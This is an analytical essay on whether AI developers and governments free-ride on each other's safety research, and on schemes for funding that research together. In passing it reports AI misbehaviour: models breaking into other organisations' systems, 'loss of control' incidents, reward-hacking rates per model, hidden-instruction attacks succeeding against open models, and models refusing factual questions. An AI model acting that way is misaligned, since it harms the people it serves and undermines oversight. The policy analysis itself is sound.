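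The count also misses most safety work on products. Z.ai has no papers in the count, but it told the institute that ten or more technical staff work on blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and on classifiers that detect harmful requests or answers. This work mainly protects Z.ai's own customers, so leaving it out makes sense when measuring what a company gives to others, but it understates how much Z.ai does about safety.

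Staff numbers are even scarcer. The institute asked every company how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Of the five that answered the survey, only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI listed eight groups and projects without saying how many people work in them. Even a full set of headcounts would be hard to compare, because the engineers who train a model often fix its behaviour as well.

Computing power is a more direct measure, because experiments on large models use a lot of it. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, breaks down how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of what Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

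That small percentage may represent a lot of money. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Much of this will have gone on serving customers. If a quarter of it went on research and development, the safety share would be about $150 million in three months, or $600 million a year. That would be more than seven times the planned budget of the British institute, and enough on its own to make American spending fit the alliance model again.

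But the one-quarter figure is a guess, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic also decides for itself which experiments count as safety work, and it has a commercial reason to do some of them.

A company's past use of computing power is better evidence of how much it devotes to safety research than its promises are. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

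### What frameworks and grades measure

Writing a safety framework takes much less effort than carrying it out. xAI has published one, but the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. OpenAI told the institute that it was still putting its framework into practice, and Google DeepMind said it had finished, but the institute can't check either answer.

The frameworks are better evidence of how developers respond to each other. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety measures. Its current policy commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Successive revisions of Google DeepMind's framework have dropped its promise to pause, and Meta has replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop "with mitigations".

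The Anthropic and OpenAI policies let a company do less when others are doing less, which is the opposite of free-riding. Many of the students in the public-goods experiments also did less when others did less, as did the four states when only the smallest contribution counted. If the policies work as written, raising the standards of the least careful developer would also remove a reason for the others to relax theirs.

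The index's overall grades are a poor measure of research effort because they also reflect whistleblowing rules, military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from one with bad practices.

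The grade for existential safety is more relevant to free-riding, because two of its four indicators are published research and support for outside researchers. The best grade was a D+. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that a year earlier Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. The reviewers gave these three companies higher grades than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but still found that none of them had an explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control.

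### How safety methods spread

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback, the modern form of preference-based training, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Anthropic adopted the method and published a cheaper version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In that version, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. An AI system then picks the less harmful of two answers, so the company needs far fewer human judgments.

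DeepSeek in turn used Anthropic's constitutional approach. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes applying it to questions without a checkable answer, with the model's own votes as feedback. The report cites better results on subjective tests, which suggests that DeepSeek wanted the method at least partly to make a better product.

DeepSeek described its adaptation of a borrowed safety method only briefly, but it has given other developers a capability method in return. In 2024 it published GRPO, a way to train a model on feedback with less compute, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek developed GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning, so the method doesn't count as safety research, although developers can also use it to train safer behaviour.

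Some developers have reused each other's safety classifiers and data. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Nvidia retrained it on its own labelled conversations and released both the new classifier and the data. In 2025, Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on one of its own models, tested it on datasets including Nvidia's, and released it for free. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, so it serves many people whom the earlier classifiers served badly.

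Both Nvidia and Alibaba published improvements, which makes this case look more like specialisation than free-riding. Llama Guard also did not stop other developers from doing similar work. Google and OpenAI later released their own classifiers, and Anthropic published its method for building them. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this work themselves, because a classifier that is slow or blocks harmless requests will annoy their customers.

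In a third case, Anthropic built Petri with Inspect, testing software that the British institute had given away. In Petri, one AI model plays the part of a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Anthropic released Petri for free in October 2025, and the British institute was among its first users. The institute got a new testing tool without paying to develop it.

These cases show that several companies reuse each other's work, but not how much. Companies choose which methods to credit in their technical reports, and they don't have to mention an idea that shaped an experiment or a paper that helped them avoid a mistake. A company that credits others carefully may therefore look more dependent than a rival that borrows just as much without disclosing it.

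### Which developers could be free-riding?

A free-riding developer would do little safety research of its own, use a lot of other people's, and cut back its own work as others published more. A company that does little safety research and also uses little of other people's is neglecting safety rather than free-riding.

DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI have no safety papers in the index, but all three have used outside work. DeepSeek adopted the constitutional method. Mistral trained one of its models with direct preference optimisation, a simpler form of preference-based training from Stanford University, as it explained in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024). xAI's safety framework sets a limit on dishonest answers, measured with MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

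This is weak evidence of free-riding. Preference-based training is now a normal part of building a chatbot, and people who publish tests hope others will use them. According to the index, Mistral's leaders often play down the risks of advanced AI, so Mistral might have skipped most safety research even if nobody else had done any. Cost is a weaker excuse for Alibaba, a very large company that has published only three safety papers since the start of 2025, though it did release Qwen3Guard.

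Anthropic published 11 safety papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025, while the combined total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell from 28 to 19. Anthropic's increase of nine matches the others' decrease, which at first seems to show perfect crowding-out.

The match is probably a coincidence. In the first five months of 2026 the other three companies published 15 papers, a yearly rate of 36, while Anthropic kept publishing about 20 a year. If Anthropic's output had been holding theirs down, theirs should have stayed low. The counts are also small, and different people compiled them before and after July 2025.

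Researchers changing jobs can produce the same pattern. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team that OpenAI dissolved, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and continued his safety research there. A move like this lowers one company's count and raises another's without changing the total, even if neither company has decided to free-ride on the other.

Comparing topics would give better evidence. Suppose Anthropic released excellent interpretability tools but did not publish its work on hacking. If its rivals then cut their interpretability research but not their research on hacking, crowding-out would be a likely explanation. An internal memo showing that a developer cancelled a project because a competitor had already published the answer would be even stronger evidence.

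The counts also fit badly with the prediction that the largest party pays the most. Anthropic has far less revenue than Google or Meta. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Perhaps revenue doesn't measure what a company has at stake, since Anthropic's whole business depends on AI, while Google could survive without it. Anthropic also says it began as a safety research lab, so its founders' views may explain more than its size does.

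### Rivals that help each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in some tests up to 70 percent of the time. Each company got an outside check from people who knew how to test a frontier model, and both published their results, so everyone else could read them.

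The two companies also supervise researchers together through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. Some of those researchers will end up working for the other company or for a third, so a company that only wanted to save money would leave this training to its rivals.

OpenAI launched a blog for alignment research in December 2025 and has released its tests of whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI and its rivals share methods more readily than simple market models would predict, perhaps because an accident at one would hurt them all. Publishing also helps a company recruit researchers, who often want others to read their work.

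### When a developer releases its weights

Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release the weights of many of their models, while Anthropic keeps its weights private. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or take the model back. People who host the model have to add their own filters and monitoring, and some will deliberately remove the safeguards.

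This passes some of the safety work to whoever deploys the model. A bank with a security team may manage well, but a small company may install the model unchanged. Zico Kolter, who co-founded the AI safety company Gray Swan, says someone hosting an open-weight model needs to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. A developer's low safety budget can therefore mean that its users are paying for the work or that nobody is doing it.

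In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares how models behave as agents. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers who hid instructions in material a model was processing succeeded against an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, but against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 percent of the time.

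Closed models aren't always better, though. The tracker also measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task:

| Model | How often it exploited a loophole |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All four of these models are closed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were among the worst, but Grok and Gemini had even higher rates. Google DeepMind has published more safety papers since the start of 2025 than any developer except Anthropic, and it made the best model on hidden instructions and the worst of these four on loopholes. A company's safety research evidently doesn't benefit all of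 its products equally. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it has also developed new safety tests with Nvidia.

The gap between models also suggests that access to published research is not enough to make a follower's models safe. Papers on hidden instructions have been freely available for years, yet some developers' models still fail badly. Those developers may lack the skill to apply the research, or they may not consider it worthwhile.

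Open-weight developers can support other people's safety research, even if they publish none themselves, by releasing model weights, which closed developers mostly withhold. University researchers depend on these weights because many interpretability experiments need access to a model's internals. The Future of Life Institute counts releasing weights as a form of deep access for outsiders. It also credits DeepSeek with releasing versions of a model saved partway through training, which researchers can use to study how its behaviour develops.

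Releasing weights also gives a developer a reason to test more thoroughly, because it can't force a new filter on people who have already downloaded the model. OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be better at dangerous biology and hacking, to see how much harm an attacker could do with them, and published the results. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had run no such test on GPT-5.5, because it keeps that model's weights and considers other tests more suitable. Keeping the weights lets OpenAI add a filter to GPT-5.5 even after its release.

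### After the incidents of 2026

Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers to strengthen its safety work after its own models and OpenAI's broke into other organisations' systems. The British institute's technical staff is roughly the same size. The benefit will mostly stay inside Anthropic if the engineers spend a few months securing the company's own test environments, but every developer could gain if they write a monitoring tool that others can install.

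In the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported. A delay may prevent an accident, but it isn't research that a rival could reuse.

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. It will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In December, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had since announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Anthropic's promise seems to have encouraged OpenAI to follow, which is the reverse of crowding-out. But both companies were also responding to the same incidents and political pressure, so OpenAI might have done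 this anyway.

Other evidence from OpenAI suggests less effort. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the same time, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. These departures suggest that announcements after an accident are an unreliable guide to what happens inside a company. They don't show that OpenAI was relying on other companies' research, or even that it spent less, since it could have hired replacements.

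A second figure for the share of Anthropic's computing power used for safety work would be more informative. If the share next year were higher than July's 6 percent, that would suggest the reassignment had led to lasting research, as long as Anthropic hadn't widened its definition of safety work. To test for crowding-out, outsiders would also need rivals' figures for the same period, based on the same definition.

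## Paying for safety research together

Governments and developers can agree to share the cost of safety research before anyone has measured how much they free-ride, but they need a rule for who pays how much. Some rules let a free-rider keep paying nothing, while others raise what it gets for each dollar it contributes or cancel the deal if it refuses to pay.

### Voluntary funds

In a voluntary fund, each contributor decides what to give. The UK AI Security Institute set up one such fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and partners could offer grants, computing power or venture capital. Amazon's cloud business promised up to £5 million in computing credits.

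By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant pays economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

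It is harder to tell how much of this money is new. OpenAI said its grant only let the project fund more of the proposals it had vetted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But OpenAI might otherwise have spent the money on its own safety research. Two of the other funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, are British public bodies that already paid for AI research.

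Canada offered up to $1 million (presumably Canadian) for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Four Canadian projects received $165,000 each for a year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists them among the sixteen projects in Canada's own safety research programme, so Canada might have paid for similar work anyway. Reserving the money for Canadians probably made it easier to justify in Ottawa, but if every partner did the same, the fund would be little more than a set of national grants with a shared application form.

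A voluntary fund still helps small countries, which can use the British institute's reviewers instead of recruiting their own. Otherwise, it gives free-riders little reason to contribute. In the four-state example, once the leader spends 100, another dollar of research is worth 40 cents to a follower, whether the follower spends it at home or through a fund. The main contributors will be those with another reason to give, such as publicity, recruitment or a sense of duty.

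Voluntary funders also struggle to plan ahead. In February the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of applications for that summer. It has since described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely in *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher can't rely on such funding when deciding whether to hire a team for five years.

The AI Safety Fund is a smaller example, paid for mainly by developers and charities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund with several philanthropic partners. It is worth a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, and supports independent research, including outside tests of frontier models. A call for proposals that closed in January 2025 covered subjects including cybersecurity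 and biosecurity.

The institute that ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The fund has since made a second round of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies could easily give more, since the whole fund is about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

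### Contributions set by national income

Each member state of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, owes a share of CERN's budget based on its national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total. A member that wants to pay less has to leave or persuade the others to shrink the budget.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project and compared it with CERN and with ITER, the international fusion reactor. The project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues worried that it might not get enough access to the models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from companies where they could do more good. In 2026 even the British institute lacked access to one of Anthropic's models, so the first worry looks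 well founded.

Income-based shares can also deter followers. In the four-state example, the fair split of 220 units left each follower worse off than letting the leader pay for everything. With the same percentage shares, a follower is worse off at every fund size, though least so at 220. But if the leader pays 130 and each follower pays 30, all four are better off. The United Nations instead limits how much of the total its largest contributor pays, capping any member's share of its regular budget at 22 percent.

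A compulsory fund may also replace research that its members already pay for. For example, each of the four states with budgets of 1,000 spends about 13 on research. If a fund charges each of them 10, they will cut their own programmes by 10 and the total won't change. The fund adds research only if it charges each state more than 13, and it must charge each state 50 to reach the efficient total of 200.

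Members can also quit. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN to save about €20 million a year, and the chancellor overruled him less than two weeks later. Austria could still have read CERN's results, which are public, but members get a vote on the budget and better chances of jobs and contracts. An AI project that published everything would need similar benefits to keep its members paying.

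### Spending targets and shared work

Under a spending target, each government promises to spend a certain percentage of national income on research at home, as NATO's members do for defence. Allies and voters can cite the target to criticise a government that falls short. The target puts no other pressure on a free-rider, which can still use everyone else's research.

Britain plans to spend about $20 on its institute for every $1 million of its economy. If France, Germany and Canada adopted the same target, they would together spend about $220 million a year, because their economies come to roughly $11 trillion. But they would first have to agree on what counts as safety research, or some of the money would go to ordinary cyber defence. They could also meet the target while duplicating each other's work, for example by each writing a similar test for hacking skill.

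Dividing the work avoids that duplication. Each institute pays for its own part, and the agreement specifies what each will produce instead of what each will spend. The international network of AI safety institutes has tried this on a small scale. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the work on hacking, and several members ran tests in their own languages.

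Suppose four institutes want four sets of tests, each of which costs 10 to write and is worth 6 to each institute. No institute will write one alone. If each writes one and shares it, each pays 10 for tests worth 24, a gain of 14. An institute that writes nothing but uses the other three sets gains 18. It is 4 better off that year, but it loses 14 in every later year if the others respond by ending the arrangement. The others will notice quickly, because a missing set of tests is much easier to spot than a budget that is a little too small.

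The arrangement still depends on every institute staying open and competent. When the American centre stopped publishing reports in 2026, a partner that had relied on it to cover a subject would have had to start from nothing. Members may also volunteer for the subjects they find easiest and leave gaps elsewhere.

Existing agreements don't go nearly this far. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. They promised to work on common standards, share information (partly through intelligence channels) and hold regular exchanges on how to test models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They also agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither government committed a sum of money or took responsibility for a research subject, so there is little that either could fail to deliver.

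### Matching contributions

In a matching scheme, a sponsor adds a fixed amount to every dollar someone else gives. This makes research cheaper for the free-rider, which may then fund some.

In the four-state example, a dollar-for-dollar match, like those in many charity appeals, would achieve nothing. Each extra unit is worth only $0.40 to a follower, so a matched dollar would buy two units worth $0.80 to it, and it would keep the dollar. For the follower to break even, the match has to add $1.50, so that its dollar buys 2.5 units.

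Each further unit is worth less, so a higher total takes a larger match. At the efficient level of 220, another unit is worth only about 0.18 to a follower. Its dollar then has to buy 5.5 units, which takes a match of $4.50. The following table assumes that the leader pays for the match and still spends its own 100:

| Added to each follower's dollar | Followers pay, in total | Match costs the leader | Total research | Each follower's gain | Leader's gain |
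|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $2.00 | 7 | 13 | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| $3.00 | 15 | 45 | 160 | 14 | 2 |
| $4.50 | 22 | 98 | 220 | 24 | −19 |

A leader that considered only its own interests would offer about $2.27, which would bring the total to 131. It would have no reason to offer $4.50, although the four states together would gain most from that offer. The followers could make up the leader's loss by each paying it a membership fee of 10 and still be better off, but each would then be tempted to skip the fee.

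Even a small match leads a government that already pays for some research to fund a bit more, because it lowers the cost of doing so. A modest match is therefore a better offer to Canada or Australia, which already contribute to the Alignment Project, than to a country that has chosen to give nothing.

The sponsor can also cheat by matching with money it would have spent anyway. Suppose the leader withdraws its own 100 and promises to add $1.50 to every dollar from the followers. If they believe the promise, they will give 40 between them and the leader will add 60. The total is still 100, but the leader now pays 40 less and the followers pay 40 more. The scheme looks like a success because three free-riders have started paying.

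Philanthropists already use matching. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety and other causes, recommended grants worth $34.33 million. About a quarter of that, $8.83 million, was in pledges that the fund would pay only if the recipients met matching requirements, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The condition matters only if donors believe the fund will withhold the money from a good project that fails to meet it.

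### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a set of pledges that bind only if enough parties make them, so nobody risks paying for half a project. The contract can also stop free-riding if it requires every party to sign, because a party that refuses cancels everyone's pledges and no longer gets the research for free.

Suppose the leader offers to pay 130 of the 220 units if all three followers pay 30 each, and otherwise to go on spending 100. Each follower gets a payoff of 185.7 if all three sign, and 184.2 if any of them refuses, because the contract then lapses. Under an ordinary agreement, where the others go ahead without it, a follower could get over 200 by staying out. If the contract instead asked each follower to pay 40, as in the fair split, all three would prefer that it lapse.

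The followers also have to believe that the deal will lapse if any of them refuses. If one does, the other three could still agree on 180 units, with the leader paying 140 and the two willing followers 20 each. All three would gain, and the one that refused would gain most, since it would pay nothing. A follower that expects such a second deal has good reason to turn down the first.

Requiring everyone's signature also gives each party a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. A lower threshold makes a deal more likely but lets some countries stay out.

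To address the fear that others won't sign, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. The testing facility costs 60 and is worth 40 to each of ten states. If all ten must pledge 6 and the bonus is 1, a state that pledges gains 34 if the others do too and 1 if they don't, while a state that holds back gets nothing either way. The organiser must have the bonus money available but doesn't expect to pay it.

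### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2019. Private contributors choose which projects to support, and a public fund tops up each project by an amount that grows with the number of contributors. A project's total funding is the sum of the square roots of its contributions, squared.

If one developer gives a project 100, the project gets 100 and no public money. If four developers give 25 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 20, which is squared to give the project 400, of which 300 is public money. The formula gives more public money to projects that many parties want, because each party will usually pay for only its own part of the benefit.

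In the four-state example, the leader would contribute about 45 and each follower about 7, and the public fund would add about 153 to reach the efficient total of 220. At those levels, the fund would add $4.50 for an extra dollar from a follower, the same rate as in the matching scheme, but only $1.20 for an extra dollar from the leader. The formula calculates these rates from the contributions, so nobody has to know in advance what the research is worth to each state. But somebody has to provide the 153, and there is no world treasury to do it.

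Within one country, a government could get the money from developers. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a compulsory insurance programme for companies that train models above a certain size. Each would pay a fee per training run, and the fee would depend on the danger:

1. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. A scoring rule would pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, which is meant to reward honesty.
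3. The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, and quadratic funding would decide which projects get it.

The fee gives developers a reason to want the research, because safer models would cost them less to insure. It also reduces the number of parties that have to cooperate, from everyone a disaster could harm to a handful of companies. None of the three developers would pay alone for the method that costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of them. With quadratic funding, each could contribute about 1.1, and the top-up would cover the remaining 6.7.

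Trout recognises that developers could abuse the formula. A company that gives 100 under its own name gets no top-up, but if it poses as ten companies giving 10 each, its project receives 1,000. Frontier developers are few and well known, so this fraud would be fairly easy to catch. Collusion is a bigger worry. Suppose two developers each plan to spend 100 on a project that helps only themselves. If they each split their money equally between the two projects, each project gets 200, half of it from the public, even though the developers would have funded the projects anyway.

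It would be hard to prove that such a pair had colluded, since companies that really value each other's research would behave the same way. An agency could refuse to top up projects whose results stay private, so that the public at least got something for its money. Trout also acknowledges that both quadratic funding and the scoring rule need more testing. A rival may also choose not to contribute because cheaper insurance for everyone would not put it ahead.

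### Could middle powers pool enough to matter?

In 2026, countries other than the United States and China have talked a good deal about cooperating on AI. In April, Britain's technology secretary named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security, and planned to publish guidance on testing models at the institutes' July meeting, ARY News reported. Britain did not join that autumn's statement by 20 countries and the EU on controlling frontier models, Chatham House noted, though its prime minister has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

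Little of this talk has involved money for safety research. Canada and Australia are the only foreign governments whose institutes help fund the Alignment Project, and France and Germany aren't on its list of funders. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one policy adviser complained at a meeting in Ottawa in mid-2026 that little had come of the Canadian prime minister's call for middle powers to work together. Private donors have contributed on a small scale. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how these countries can make AI safer.

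They could afford much more. If France, Germany and Canada matched Britain's planned rate of spending, the four countries would have about $300 million a year, enough for eight funds the size of the Alignment Project. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, suggests a wider group of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Their economies total about $40 trillion, so the same rate would bring in $800 million, or ten times the British institute's planned budget.

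ECFR wants such a club to share the cost of developing frontier AI, but $800 million is less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three months. The same sum would pay for a lot of safety research, since the Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000. The club would probably run short of experienced researchers before it ran short of money.

Pooling can also leave the followers worse off in the four-state example. If the three followers decide as one, their combined stake is 120, so they want a total of 120. The leader wants only 100, so it can stop paying and save its 100. If it does, total research rises by 20, but each follower pays 40 and is about 33 worse off than when it left everything to the leader.

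If Canada and Germany do more safety work, American developers are unlikely to drop their own, since much of it protects their sales. The US government might well spend less on public testing, though. The middle powers could guard against this by paying for work that the United States is unlikely to do, such as tests in their own languages and independent checks on American companies. They could also make part of their funding conditional on an American contribution.

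A larger budget wouldn't give middle powers access to AI companies' unreleased models or let them stop a dangerous release. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. Middle powers can still pay for a lot of research that doesn't need anyone's permission, including theory, testing software and experiments on models whose weights are public.

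## Making access and market entry depend on one's own safety work

A government that contributes nothing to a research fund can still read the papers the fund paid for. To get it to contribute, the governments that do pay have to withhold something else it wants, such as computing power or a market for its companies' products. The same approach can work on developers, which need customers and insurance.

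### What a club can withhold

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy of this kind for climate policy, a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, the only coalitions that lasted without a penalty cut emissions very little. With a small tariff, a large coalition held together and cut emissions substantially. A higher minimum carbon price required a larger tariff.

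Members can impose the tariff on outsiders even though they can't exclude them from the benefits of climate action. A modest tariff can also leave members better off, so outsiders have reason to expect them to impose it. A threat to withhold safety research is weaker on both counts. Nobody can take back research that is already public, and keeping new methods from a careless outsider can hurt the members themselves.

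If two of the three developers withhold their safety method from the third because it refuses to help pay for it, the third's yearly chance of an accident stays two percentage points higher. That adds 2 to the expected damage for each of the others, so the third can guess that they will give in and share the method. A careless state can make the same guess, and a state is even harder than a developer to make pay for the damage afterwards.

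In the four-state example, a follower gains 32 by staying out of the fair split while the others proceed and publish everything. The club must therefore withhold benefits worth at least 32 to that follower. If it withheld only research, it would have to keep back about 99 of its 180 units, which would deny a lot of safety to a state that might have an accident. Requiring a smaller contribution from followers would lower the penalty needed. If the leader contributed 130 and each follower 30, a penalty of about 24 would be enough.

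Computing power is one of the safer things to withhold. A club could run a cluster for safety experiments and reserve it for contributors. Outsiders would run fewer experiments, but they could still read the club's results, and they wouldn't get hardware they might use to train something dangerous. The club could also let only contributors vote on which research to fund and which tests to treat as standard.

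Faster approval of models may be better still. Members could accept each other's test results, so that a company from a member country has its model tested once for all their markets. A company from outside would go through each member's tests separately. This penalty subjects a careless country's models to more testing, and members can impose it without endangering themselves.

A club that offers members early access to results has to be careful about which results it withholds from others. A follower that gets a new interpretability tool six months late loses some time, but might have taken that long to adopt it anyway. Six months is far too long to wait for a warning that a widely used model has a dangerous flaw. The club would have to share such warnings with everyone immediately, along with fixes for systems already in use.

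The penalties may also lead some countries that can't use the club's computers to build their own, which would give them less reason to listen to the club. The club could let a country without money or trained staff contribute in other ways, such as by testing models in its own language.

A club also needs something outsiders want. Australia, Britain and Canada could share an excellent research programme and still have little to withhold from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The EU has a large market, and developers must already meet safety rules to sell there.

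### Safety rules for entering a market

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than ten trillion trillion calculations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

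A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, test with up-to-date methods and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Meta declined to sign but still has to obey the law. The code encourages developers to improve on existing safety methods but doesn't require it.

A free-riding developer could probably meet most of these duties without discovering anything. It could install Inspect, run published tests, hire an outside evaluator and copy a rival's safeguards. It would have to keep copying, because the duties require up-to-date methods and the standard rises as other people's research improves. It would also need staff who can run the tests properly. Some of them might go on to do research of their own, as the model of absorptive capacity suggests, but the law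 wouldn't require it.

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies more on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. A developer can base its framework on other companies' published ones and use tests that others developed. The part of the law closest to research is a plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on later budgets.

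New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to disclose information and act carefully, but not to do research. They must publish how they manage severe risks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

The same test applies to Illinois's SB 315 and other state measures on frontier developers. If a law requires a company to hire an auditor, for example, the auditor checks whether the company does what it claims. This adds to the world's safety research only if the auditor has to develop a new way of checking and then publishes it.

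The size of the fines affects how much notice developers take. A breach of California's law costs at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU's maximum would be nearly $1 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. Governments can also sue, as California did to OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit may cost a developer more than a fine, but it punishes carelessness, so it doesn't threaten a careful company that borrows all of its methods.

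Safety rules can still do a lot of good, provided they don't let one company shift its work onto another, as happened in the model where a weak rule backfired. Someone who lives near a hospital that uses AI agents benefits if the agents' developer adopts a good safety method, whoever invented it. The rules do less to increase the supply of new methods, though they may help indirectly by giving every developer a reason to want better and cheaper ones.

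### Letting companies borrow, but at a price

Governments can make companies pay for safety research they take from others, as European chemicals law does. Under the REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register safety data before selling the substance, a rule known as "no data, no market". If another company has already tested the substance on vertebrate animals, the newcomer may not repeat the test and must instead ask for the existing results and pay a share of the cost.

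Suppose an AI law worked the same way. One of the three developers is considering a safety method that costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of them, and the other two can use it to meet their legal duties only if they each pay a third of the cost. The inventor then pays about 3.3 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 it gains, so it goes ahead.

This would be easier for test suites than for ideas. A regulator can see which company submitted a test report but would struggle to decide how much a new training method draws on a paper from three years ago. A fee could also lead a developer to use a worse method because it is free. The law would therefore work best where companies would otherwise pay to repeat a test, and where the price of sharing is lower than the cost of repeating it.

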